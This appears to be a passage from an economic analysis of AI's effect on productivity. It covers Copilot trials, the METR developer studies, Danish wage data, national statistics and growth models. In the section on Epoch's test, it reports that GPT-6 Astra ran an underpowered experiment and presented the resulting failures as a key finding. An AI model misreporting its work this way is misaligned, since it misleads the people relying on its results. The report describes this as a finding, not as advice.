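| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences | 300 diaries | 11 people doing set tasks | from 1.3 hours saved to 0.6 lost per task |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 3,549 licences | 1,716 users | 2,535 people, not randomly assigned | 10 to 19 minutes, apparently per task per day |
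| Digital Transformation Agency | about 5,765 licences | 831 in the final survey | none | about an hour a day on a few tasks |
| Australian Treasury | 218 staff | staff and manager surveys | none | not measured |

Both British departments in the table also took part in the cross-government trial, so their results are not fully independent of it. All the savings are participants' own estimates, except those from the small test with set tasks.

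### Can people tell how much time AI saves them?

A randomised trial with software developers gives strong reason to doubt such estimates. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI for each. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

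The tasks took two hours on average. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them 20%, so a task that takes two hours without AI would have taken almost two hours and 23 minutes with it, and the developer would have remembered an hour and 36 minutes. Economics experts had predicted that AI would save 39% of the time, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Earlier coding studies had found gains, but with weaker measures. Becker and colleagues cite experiments with speedups of 21% and 56% on artificial tasks, such as building a very basic web server. In field studies, developers with AI produced 14% to 51% more by measures such as lines of code or the number of submitted changes. Developers can raise those numbers by writing longer code or splitting a job into smaller pieces. In the 2025 trial, they had to define each task before learning whether they could use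 AI, so they had much less opportunity to do this.

The 19% slowdown does not apply to most jobs. These developers knew their projects extremely well, the projects were large and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool before. With just 16 people, the plausible range was also wide, from 2% to 39% longer. The finding about self-assessment is more useful for judging the government trials. Experienced professionals who logged their time on every task misjudged whether AI sped them up or slowed them down, so civil servants recalling an average day could also be badly wrong.

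METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and employed the developers for the first trial, began repeating the experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, including coding agents that can carry out a whole task. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had been in the first trial and 4% less for the 47 newcomers (METR, 2026). Both results are uncertain enough to be consistent with no saving, as they range from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

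METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to risk doing by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. If developers withheld a fifth of their work, and AI would have halved the time for it, a measured saving of 4% on the rest would mean a saving of about 13% overall.

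METR also cut the pay for the follow-up from US$150 an hour to US$50, which may have discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. The results suggest that AI tools improved quickly during 2025, but the study does not give a reliable figure for the time saved.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

If AI saves time across a whole job, the savings might show up in workers' pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, looked for these effects in Denmark. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers, teachers and office clerks. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay and hours. They then compared how pay and hours changed for chatbot users and similar non-users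 after ChatGPT appeared, which let them separate the effect of chatbots from differences that already existed.

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, pay and hours had not changed measurably, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots daily or reported large gains. Employment and wage bills at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not change compared with other workplaces.

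*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Humlum and Vestergaard, found that users reported an average time saving of 3%. If employers had passed all of that on as higher pay, wages would have risen by more than 2%, which the later version rules out. So either the saving was smaller than users thought, or not all of it reached their pay.

The study cannot show whether output rose, though it is sometimes read as evidence that output did not rise. The researchers had company revenue data only up to 2022, so they could not test whether firms that used chatbots produced more. The study's finding that hours did not change matches what the Commission's forecast assumes. Pay may respond slowly or through job changes. Chatbot users were more likely to have moved to a new occupation, and pay grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than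 for other workers, but too few moved to affect the average.

### From time saved to extra output

The national formula assumes that each hour saved goes to equally valuable work. In the Danish study, 85% of chatbot users spent the saved time on other tasks, as did 89% of those with time to spare at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. About 60% of the British group also used it to improve their work or plan ahead. Some staff at the Department for Business and Trade used it for training or a lunchtime walk. These are sensible uses of time, but economists should not value all of them at the worker's average output, because someone who saves half an hour will usually turn to something that wasn't urgent enough to do before.

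Workers spend part of the time they save on new work that AI creates. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 17% of users in workplaces with active AI programmes had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, such as reviewing AI output or writing policies for its use. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions had to check whether Copilot's search results were relevant and concluded that doing the job by hand "would have been better". People may not count this checking when they estimate how much time AI saved them on a draft or a search.

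Speeding up one stage of work can also slow down a later one. Suppose a developer takes four hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. AI cuts the writing to three hours, but the result is longer and less familiar, so the review takes an hour and a half. The developer saves 25% of their time, but the two together save only 10%. If review was already limiting how many changes the team could finish, the team will now finish fewer.

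There is some evidence from software companies that AI use can create problems that a trial of individual workers would miss. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data from the software company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers kept their gains, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change all grew several times faster than those gains. Faros sells tools for measuring this kind of work. Its data also do not come from an experiment, so fast-growing teams or harder projects could explain part of the rise.

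The choice of tasks also inflates the savings. Civil servants used Copilot when they expected it to help, so the diaries mostly describe work that suited it. The Commission applies its saving to 70% of all exposed tasks, including many that people in these trials chose to do without AI. The 7% saving on hard tasks partly allows for this, but that figure does not come from a trial.

### Reasons the savings could be larger

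The government trials used office assistants from 2024, and some agencies also restricted them. Treasury staff found Copilot worse than AI products they had used elsewhere, partly because of the department's security settings. Newer models do better in at least one experiment, the one behind the 20% national estimate. Its unadjusted gain of 50% in earnings per minute is equivalent to doing the same work in a third less time.

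People also need practice. In the Australian public service trial, 75% of those who had received at least three forms of training felt confident using Copilot, compared with 47% of those who had received one. Treasury staff struggled to find time to learn. A 14-week trial includes much of the time people spend learning a tool but ends before they see most of the benefit. A trial that gives AI to scattered individuals also cannot measure what happens when a whole office reorganises around it.

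Improvements in quality are harder to measure than time savings but can be worth as much. A clearer letter may save its reader time even if it takes just as long to write. In the survey at the Department for Work and Pensions, 73% of users thought their work had improved. Staff with dyslexia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder or hearing loss described larger benefits in several trials, including being able to take on work they had previously found difficult. The Government Digital Service also understated the gains of its heaviest users, because it counted every saving of more than an hour a day as exactly an hour.

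### What range do the trials support?

For tasks that suit AI, a saving of roughly 10% to 30% seems reasonable. The customer-support study's 12% is near the bottom of that range, and METR's 18% for its returning developers is near the middle. The two experiments with set tasks had larger savings, of 33% and 40%, but real jobs involve more checking and interruptions. The Commission's assumed saving of 21.5% is also near the middle. With the Commission's other inputs unchanged, the range corresponds to a GDP gain of A$54 billion to A$162 billion a year.

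The time saved over a whole working week is also consistent with the Commission's calculation, which implies that AI will save 3% of all labour by the mid-2030s. British civil servants reported saving 6% of their time, and Danish workers in exposed occupations reported saving 3%. If jobs like theirs made up half of all work and nobody else saved any time, the national saving would be between 1.5% and 3%, even with tools that are now two years old.

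The weaker assumption is that all of this time becomes output. Among these studies of real jobs, only the customer support study measured a clear rise in finished work, and support agents can use the time they save to take the next call. If half of the saved time produced nothing of value, the range would fall to between A$27 billion and A$81 billion. To reach A$116 billion despite that loss, AI would have to save 43% of the labour on each task, slightly more than ChatGPT saved in the writing experiment.

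## Has AI appeared in national productivity statistics?

AI has not clearly appeared in national productivity statistics. American productivity has grown faster since 2023 than in the years before, but most economists who have looked for AI's share of the increase found it small. Australia has had no lasting increase in productivity growth. The Productivity Commission estimates that AI will add about 0.4 of a percentage point to Australia's annual labour productivity growth, but the official figures often swing by more than that from one quarter to the next.

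### The latest figures

The table shows growth in output per hour worked. The American figures cover private businesses only, while the other two cover the whole economy.

| Country | September quarter 2026 | Year to September 2026 | Earlier average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.9% | 0.6% | 1.1% a year in the 2010s |
| United States | 0.9% | 2.1% | 1.5% a year, 2005 to 2022 |
| Britain | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.3% a year, 2009 to 2019 |

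Australia's quarterly productivity growth of 0.9% was its best in five quarters and followed a 0.6% fall in the March quarter, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics. American productivity grew by the same amount, but Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported 3.6% because American statisticians convert quarterly growth to a yearly rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reported growth of 2.1% over the full year, which implies a yearly rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters.

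Britain's Office for National Statistics has changed how it counts working hours because the household survey it relied on increasingly overstated them (Taylor, 2026, *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*). The new method raises estimated productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7% to 1.3% a year. Over ten years, the correction adds about 6% to output per hour, more than the 4.3% that the Productivity Commission expects from AI in Australia.

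*Q3 2026* (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026) reports that British output per hour is now 8.8% above its 2019 level. Its figures imply that about three-quarters of the rise came in the past two years. That timing could reflect AI or a late recovery from the pandemic, since growth since 2019 has averaged about 1.2% a year, close to the pace before 2019. The statistics office has so far published the new series only for the whole economy, so nobody can use it to check whether the industries that use AI most led the rise.

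### Spending on AI and using it

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive. Suppose a company spends A$1 billion on an Australian data centre, including A$600 million on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by A$1 billion and imports by A$600 million, so the project adds A$400 million to GDP, but only during construction.

In Australia's latest accounts, business investment rose by 14.2% over the year to September, driven by data centres and energy infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *Australia's GDP rises 0.3 pct in Q3* (2026). But imports, only some of which were for data centres, grew by 3.6% in the September quarter while exports barely rose, and net trade took 0.9 percentage points off GDP growth.

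PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reported an estimate that AI-related activity could be driving about a third of US growth. Economists at Goldman Sachs argued that AI investment had added little to US GDP in 2025, but Morningstar's *5 myths about AI’s economic impact, and what the data actually shows* disputes this. Such estimates depend heavily on how much imported equipment the forecaster subtracts.

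Once a data centre opens, it adds to the country's capital, which can raise labour productivity through capital deepening. It also employs few people for the value it produces, which raises the national average for labour productivity even if its customers become no more productive. AI raises multifactor productivity (MFP) only if it helps firms produce more from the same labour and capital.

Firms can make that gain without owning the equipment. In an American survey summarised by RIETI, a Japanese research institute, most firms that used AI rented it from providers and invested little themselves. If an Australian firm rents AI from an overseas provider, statisticians subtract the subscription from its output as a purchased service, and GDP rises only if the firm's extra output or other savings are worth more than the fee. Australia could therefore host many data centres without its firms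 becoming more productive, or benefit from AI that runs entirely overseas.

The American national accounts have no separate entry for AI (Highfill and Samuels, 2026, *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*), so economists have to estimate the effect of AI use indirectly.

### The dispute over the American pick-up

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the customer-support study, argued in February 2026 that the gains had become visible. New data had cut estimated US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept expanding. He estimated that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, almost double the average of the past decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). He concluded that the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase", but said that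 several more periods of growth would be needed to confirm it.

The jobs revision does little to support this conclusion. American employers have about 160 million people on their payrolls, so counting 403,000 fewer jobs raises estimated output per worker by only about 0.25%. The 2.7% growth rate was also not new, as the Labor Department had already reported the same rate for 2024, according to Marketplace (2025).

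Philip Luck makes the opposite case in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He argues that firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 and have since let the surplus go. If a firm employs 110 people for work that 100 could do, its output per worker rises by 10% when the extra ten leave, even with no new technology. The national figures fit this account, since annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output growth hardly changed.

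AI that replaced labour could produce the same national pattern, so Luck also compared industries. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted which industries had slowed their growth in hours worked after 2022, but the number of surplus workers an industry had kept did. This is good evidence against a large effect from early chatbots, but it is much weaker evidence about AI agents because the detailed industry productivity data ended in 2024.

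*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco analysis, reports that output per hour in American businesses rose by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. It attributes 1.3 percentage points of that growth to additional capital and more intensive use of workers and equipment, 0.7 points to multifactor productivity (MFP), and the remaining half a point or so to changes in workers' skills and experience.

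Luck's finding that growth in capital slowed and Li's result can both hold, because Li measures capital per hour worked. If capital grows by 3% a year and hours by 2%, capital per hour grows by about 1%. If capital growth then slows to 2.5% and hours stop growing, capital per hour grows by 2.5%.

MFP growth of 0.7% a year is only slightly faster than the 0.5% that Li gives for 2005 to 2022. If AI accounted for the whole difference, it would be adding 0.2 percentage points a year to MFP. That is much less than the 2% growth of the late 1990s and early 2000s, but close to the 0.23 points a year that the Productivity Commission forecasts for Australia. The American data are evidence against a boom, but they don't rule out a gain of the size the Commission expects. Luck cites a lower, more recent figure of 0.07% growth over the year to March 2026, from the San Francisco Fed's measure of MFP,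 which adjusts for how hard firms are using their workers and equipment.

Other industry comparisons are mixed. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026), productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Yet Li finds that information, finance and education, all heavy users of AI, contributed no more to national productivity growth in 2024–25 than in 2006–2019. Among the heaviest users, only professional services contributed more. Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, find in their main model that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust when they changed their assumption about when AI became widespread.

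In a review of the evidence, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), Federal Reserve staff judged that AI's effect on national productivity had been small so far and that the pick-up in productivity growth probably reflected causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, thinks AI may have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. American productivity grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for roughly one twenty-eighth of the growth. No published calculation supports Furman's judgement, but it is close to the total of 0.65% implied by a gain of 0.2 points a year since early 2023.

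The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) also tests whether the United States has entered a lasting period of fast growth like the one in the 1990s. It uses a statistical model to compare recent data with past fast and slow periods. The estimated probability of a fast period was 57% based on labour productivity but only 21% based on MFP. When the researchers gave the model data only up to 1997, its results were also inconclusive about the boom then under way. Luck rejects the comparison with the 1990s because output growth sped up then, whereas today growth in hours worked has slowed. The difference is real but matters less if employers are short of workers and use AI to keep output growing.

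Luck calculates that the US federal government would borrow about US$2.2 trillion more over ten years if the labour-driven part of the pick-up reversed completely. Little of that depends on the CBO's forecast for AI of 0.1 of a percentage point a year, which is worth about US$300 billion by Luck's figures.

### How much firms use AI

Treasury found that two-thirds of Australian businesses use AI but fewer than one in ten call their use significant, which helps explain why so little shows up in the productivity statistics. If the businesses with significant use produced a tenth of the country's output and AI had made them 10% more productive, national productivity would be 1% higher. Spread over three years, that gain would add about 0.3 of a percentage point a year, which is easy to miss in figures that move as much as Australia's. The true effect could be larger, because Treasury expects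 big firms to adopt AI faster.

Danielle Wood, the Productivity Commission's chair, told CommBank that Australia was behind the United States, Britain and Canada in adopting AI. She also wanted firms to move from using AI to write emails and take minutes to reorganising their businesses. Carollo and colleagues found that adoption was growing rapidly in the United States, but that most firms there too still used AI lightly or not at all. In the US Census Bureau's business survey, adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, and Switzer reports that Treasury's list for Australia is similar.

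Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. The executives reported that AI had raised productivity and expected larger gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. However, the measured gains were smaller than those they perceived. The executives may be seeing improvements before these reach the accounts, or they may be overestimating, as the software developers in METR's trial did.

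The executives attributed most of their gains to new products and higher demand, and less to cutting costs. The Commission's formula counts only savings on existing work, so it may leave out much of what these firms value. But a firm that wins customers from a competitor gains sales without necessarily making the country more productive. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) found that public companies increasingly credit AI when they discuss productivity with investors, though they have an obvious interest in doing so.

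AI can produce large gains in a few uses while national productivity figures remain weak. Goldman Sachs found gains of about 30% in two specific uses but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). Furman estimates that perhaps 10% of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it, while most have hardly started. Some have become less productive because they hired people to work out how to use AI but have not yet increased their output.

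### The productivity J-curve

Those last firms are at the bottom of what economists call the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first understates actual productivity and later overstates it. This happens because firms spend money and staff time on reorganising, and statisticians do not count most of this as investment.

A hypothetical firm has 100 employees and produces A$10 million a year. For two years, five employees stop serving customers and redesign the firm's work around AI. They then return to their old jobs, and the new methods raise output to A$11 million a year.

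| Year | Measured output | Value of the redesign work | Measured MFP, compared with the start | MFP if statisticians counted the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A$10.0m | none | same | same |
| 1 | A$9.5m | A$0.5m | 5% lower | same |
| 2 | A$9.5m | A$0.5m | 5% lower | same |
| 3 | A$11.0m | none | 10% higher | 9% higher |

In the first two years the firm is as productive as before, but part of what it produces is a better way of working, which it does not sell. By the third year it has in effect invested A$1 million. If such an investment normally earns 10% a year, A$100,000 of the extra output is the return on it. Statisticians who don't count the investment attribute that return to MFP, so they overstate the MFP gain by one percentage point.

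For the same effect to hide a 1% gain in Australia's output, firms would have to be spending about 1% of GDP, or A$30 billion a year, on reorganisation that nobody counts. Using a chatbot to write emails requires very little reorganisation. Defenders of the forecasts therefore cannot rely fully on both light use and hidden investment to explain why gains have not appeared in the statistics. If firms use AI lightly, they are probably not making large hidden investments, and a later jump in productivity would have to come from changes they have not yet begun.

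The J-curve is also too flexible to prove much by itself, because an economist can describe weak figures as the dip and strong ones as the recovery. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February that there might or might not be a J-curve for AI.

### Gains that GDP misses

If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter instead of paying a professional A$300, GDP falls by A$300 even though the person has the letter and keeps the money. GDP recovers if they spend the money on something else and the professional finds other work, but it still doesn't include the value of the free letter. That missing value could be large, because competition between AI developers has pushed prices for users towards zero, as Slok observes in Fortune (2026).

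Cheap AI is easier for statisticians to account for when businesses use it. If an accounting firm uses AI to serve more clients, the additional fees enter GDP even if the AI was free. Improvements in quality are harder to measure. If the firm gives better advice for the same fee, statisticians have to judge how much better it is, and often record no change.

Productivity statistics are most likely to miss gains in government services, because statisticians value some of these services by what they cost to provide. If a department uses AI to do the same work with 5% fewer staff, its measured output falls along with its costs, and its measured productivity hardly changes. The time savings that civil servants reported in the Copilot trials could therefore be real without appearing in the statistics. Treasury noted that labour productivity in Australia's market sector rose by 1.5% over the year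 to December 2025, compared with 1.0% for the whole economy. Measurement problems could explain some of that gap, though the gap would exist without AI too.

### Are the gains delayed or absent?

AI's effect on national productivity could plausibly be delayed. According to the San Francisco Fed (2026), about four decades passed between the first commercial electric lighting and the motors that transformed factories. But the statistics would also be flat for now if firms were gaining nothing from AI. More detailed data could help distinguish between these explanations.

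| Evidence | If gains are delayed | If there is little to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time spent on training and redesigning work | rises, then falls as output grows | stays low, or rises without higher output later |
| Early adopters compared with similar firms | fall behind or stay level, then pull ahead | never pull ahead |
| MFP in each industry | rises first where firms use AI most deeply | shows no link with AI use |

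Researchers could collect much of this now. Adding company revenue after 2022 to the Danish study of chatbot users would show whether firms that encouraged AI produced more. Luck's comparison of industries would be more informative with data for 2025 and 2026, when firms had access to AI agents. The AI DATA Act, a bipartisan US Senate bill, would expand the government's collection of data on AI. The Australian Bureau of Statistics could ask businesses how many hours they spend reorganising around AI and match the answers to their later output.

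National statistics cannot reveal AI's effect on productivity in time to be useful. Suppose Australia's yearly productivity growth typically differs from its average by one percentage point, and each year's difference is independent of the last. Even if economists knew exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, they would need about 25 years of data to distinguish an extra 0.4 points a year from chance, whereas the Commission's forecast covers only ten years.

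Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, an economist known for doubting that new technology will restore fast growth, have a US$400 bet on how much American productivity will grow this decade. The result won't show how much of that growth came from AI.

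## Are the estimates too low for what AI can now do?

The official estimates are probably too low for office and computer work, because most of their inputs describe AI from 2023 or earlier. Newer inputs raise the Productivity Commission's estimate to between two and four times its published size. Far larger gains are possible if AI takes over scientific research, including research on AI itself, but they depend on how much work still has to wait for people.

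### Old inputs and new models

The exposure figure of 20% is based on ratings of what language models could do in 2023. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI systems have solved famous open problems in mathematics. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in one controlled test, a model anyone can download built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about US$1,000 each. Models can also operate ordinary programs by themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that fills in online forms, updates customer records and tests software. The model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at roughly 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for an earlier OpenAI model.

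Costs have also fallen much faster than the Commission assumed. Its adoption rate for custom systems relies on computing costs falling by 22% a year, which would cut them to about a twelfth over ten years. The research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The price of AI therefore fell about as much in one year as the Commission's source expected computing costs to fall in ten. In January 2025, scoring 75% on an exam of PhD-level science questions cost 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

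The price of a given level of AI performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Even at the slower rate, the price would fall to a twelfth in about 19 months.

To get finished work, though, a firm pays more than the price of a test score, because it also pays for failed attempts and for people to check the results. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for market costs. Some of the fall in price may reflect investors' willingness to fund losses. Cheaper computing also matters less for custom systems, where engineering is the main obstacle, than for agents, which need little custom engineering.

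A rough recalculation shows how much the inputs matter. Suppose exposure is 50%, the share of tasks that language models could at least partly automate on the broader reading of the 2023 ratings. Keep the Commission's adoption rate of 70%, and raise the labour saving to a third, as in the recent experiment with consultants, analysts and managers. The Commission's formula then gives

0.50 × 0.70 × (½ × 0.53 × 0.333 + ½ × 0.333) ≈ 0.089

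Multifactor productivity rises by 8.9% and labour productivity by 16.8%, worth about A$450 billion a year. Spread over a decade, the labour productivity gain is about 1.6 percentage points of growth a year from AI alone, more than Treasury expects from all sources combined.

These inputs are generous, because AI probably helps less with the tasks that only the broader reading includes. If AI saved a third of the labour on the original 20% of tasks but only 7% on the other 30%, MFP would rise by 4.7% and GDP by about A$237 billion. That is still double the published estimate, and it assumes no further progress after 2026.

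### How well do models do real jobs?

Benchmark scores have risen much faster than AI's effect on the economy. OpenAI built a test called GDPval from realistic tasks in many occupations, and models matched industry experts on it shortly after its release. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* points out that the economic impact has still been muted. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and an answer that is easy to grade, but much of a real job is working out what the task is.

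Scores are lower on tests that use real work, but they are also rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. When the test began, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 the best agent succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

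*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) also tested models on the work of Epoch AI's own staff, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded the results against the standard Epoch sets for employees. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with too small a computing allowance, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

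In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

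AI can save time on a task even when its work falls short of the requirements. Suppose a report takes an analyst ten hours, and AI produces a draft that meets 65% of the requirements. If the analyst needs four hours to check and repair the draft, AI has saved 60% of the time, enough for the task to count as exposed. If finding the errors takes ten hours, AI has saved no time. The test results are therefore good evidence that AI cannot yet replace these workers, but they do not show how much it can help them.

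### Can AI be transformative if growth is only 1.2%?

Bill Browne notes in The New Daily's *Govt is hyping artificial intelligence, but its figures tell another story* (2026) that the Intergenerational Report mentions AI 478 times. Shortly before the report's release, the communications minister, Anika Wells, said that "AGI is already here". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match human experts across most kinds of work.

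Browne argues that Treasury's figure of 1.2% annual productivity growth is far too low if ministers are right about AI. People who expect AGI talk of growth of 10%, 30% or even 100%. If 1.2% is right, AI will have fallen far short of what its makers are trying to build. Browne says Treasury's numbers are what we would expect "from a world in which AI doesn't exist", and notes that productivity was growing at the same rate ten years ago, before ChatGPT.

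Treasury would dispute that last point, because it is counting on AI to help raise growth from today's lower rate to 1.2%. The rest of the argument depends on what AGI means. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, defines it as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls the newest Claude model "almost" AGI by this standard. But the definition excludes physical work, dealing with other people and most whole jobs. AI could meet it while national productivity grew slowly for several years, though it is much harder to believe that growth would then stay at 1.2% for four decades.

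The arithmetic does not support defending Treasury's forecast as a cautious average over very different futures. If there is a 10% chance that AI raises productivity growth to 10% a year, that alone adds a full percentage point to the average. Growth in every other future would then have to average about 0.2%, well below Treasury's own downside case, for the overall average to be 1.2%. If growth would otherwise be 0.8%, an average of 1.2% allows only about a 4% chance of 10% growth, even assuming AI brings no ordinary gains in the other futures.

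The reply is stronger if 1.2% is a median, meaning that growth is as likely to be above it as below. A 10% chance of extreme growth barely changes the median, however extreme the growth would be. A median also suits a budget, because a government that used an average would be planning to spend revenue from a boom that probably won't happen. But a median doesn't show how much the possible outcomes differ. After forty years, growth of 10% a year would make output per hour 45 times as high as today, compared with 1.6 times at 1.2%.

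Browne's criticism therefore applies most strongly to Treasury's range. The highest of its three cases is 2% a year, so none of them covers an economy in which AI does most of the work that experts do now. Treasury can reasonably consider that outcome unlikely and keep 1.2% as its main assumption, but omitting that outcome from a forty-year projection is harder to justify when a minister says the technology has already arrived.

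### What do task-based estimates leave out?

A task-based estimate covers only work that people already do, so it would count a cheaper way to make an existing drug but not the discovery of a new one. Similarly, an economist who applied the method to the World Wide Web in 1990 could have counted faster mail and cheaper catalogues, but not the search engines and online businesses that followed.

The Productivity Commission, which left faster science out of its figure, cited the transistor, the computer and the web as discoveries on which today's living standards depend. To include such effects, economists need a model in which the economy produces ideas as well as goods. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments with a simple equation for an economy in which AI can do any job:

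Y = A·K^β

Y, A and K again stand for output, MFP and capital, and β measures how strongly output responds to more capital. The equation no longer includes hours of human work, because firms can build more AI instead of hiring. With the Commission's exponent of 0.47 on capital, doubling capital without adding workers raises output by only 39%, so growth from investment alone fades. If machines can do all the work, doubling them has the same effect as doubling equipment and workers together. β is then 1, so doubling capital doubles output, and investment alone can keep the economy growing.

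Automated research would make growth accelerate. Suppose each doubling of capital also produces discoveries that raise A by 10%. Output then rises 2.2-fold, and each unit of capital generates 10% more output to reinvest. If the economy takes 20 years to double its capital the first time, it takes about 18 the second time and less than 8 the eleventh. If this process continued indefinitely, output would become infinite after about 220 years. If each doubling raised A by 50%, output would become infinite after 60 years.

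No real economy can reach infinite output, so the equation must eventually stop holding as land, energy or something else limits growth. The calculation also shows that growth that is "explosive" in the mathematical sense can start very slowly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* finds that standard research-based growth models robustly predict such growth once AI can substitute for human labour. It also acknowledges that adding AI workers may not be enough if growth depends on institutions.

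The feedback could begin sooner in AI research, where better software lets the same computers run more automated researchers. Economists describe the feedback's strength by r, the number of times the effective research workforce doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is 1.5, doubling the effort multiplies the workforce by 2.8, more than enough to supply the next doubling. If r is below 1, progress slows because the workforce grows too slowly to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

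Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates for r between 1.2 and 1.9, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). If r stayed in that range after AI took over all of the research, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance at ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. The estimates are very uncertain, and automation has not yet raised research productivity enough to start this acceleration, though according to the paper newer systems are approaching that point.

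*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains why complete automation matters so much. If people still do even a few essential research tasks, those tasks account for a growing share of the cost of research as the automated tasks become cheap, and eventually they determine how fast the whole field can move.

### What if some tasks stay with people?

The same limit applies to ordinary jobs. Suppose someone works 40 hours a week and AI can take over tasks that fill 32 of them, or 80%. The other eight hours go to meetings, judgement calls and visits to clients, which AI does not speed up.

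| AI's speed on 80% of the tasks | Hours needed for the old week's work | Possible output in 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the worker | 40 | same |
| Twice as fast | 24 | 1.7 times |
| Ten times as fast | 11.2 | 3.6 times |
| A hundred times as fast | 8.3 | 4.8 times |
| Instant | 8 | 5 times |

Once AI is fast, extending it to more tasks raises output much more than speeding up the tasks it already does. If AI does 80% of a worker's 40 hours of tasks, going from ten times as fast to instant adds only 40% to output. That brings output to five times the original, the most it can reach while the other eight hours of work take as long as before. If AI then took over half of those eight hours, the worker could produce ten times the original output.

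A fivefold productivity gain in some jobs also leads to a smaller gain across the economy. Suppose those jobs account for 30% of all costs, and the economy needs their output in fixed proportion to everything else. The fivefold gain cuts the cost of that output by 80%, which saves 24% of all costs. Once the freed workers have moved to other jobs, the same resources can produce about 32% more. Even if all the work in those jobs became instant, the gain would be only 43%. Bottlenecks can therefore prevent explosive growth while still allowing an MFP gain about 14 times the Commission's 2.3%.

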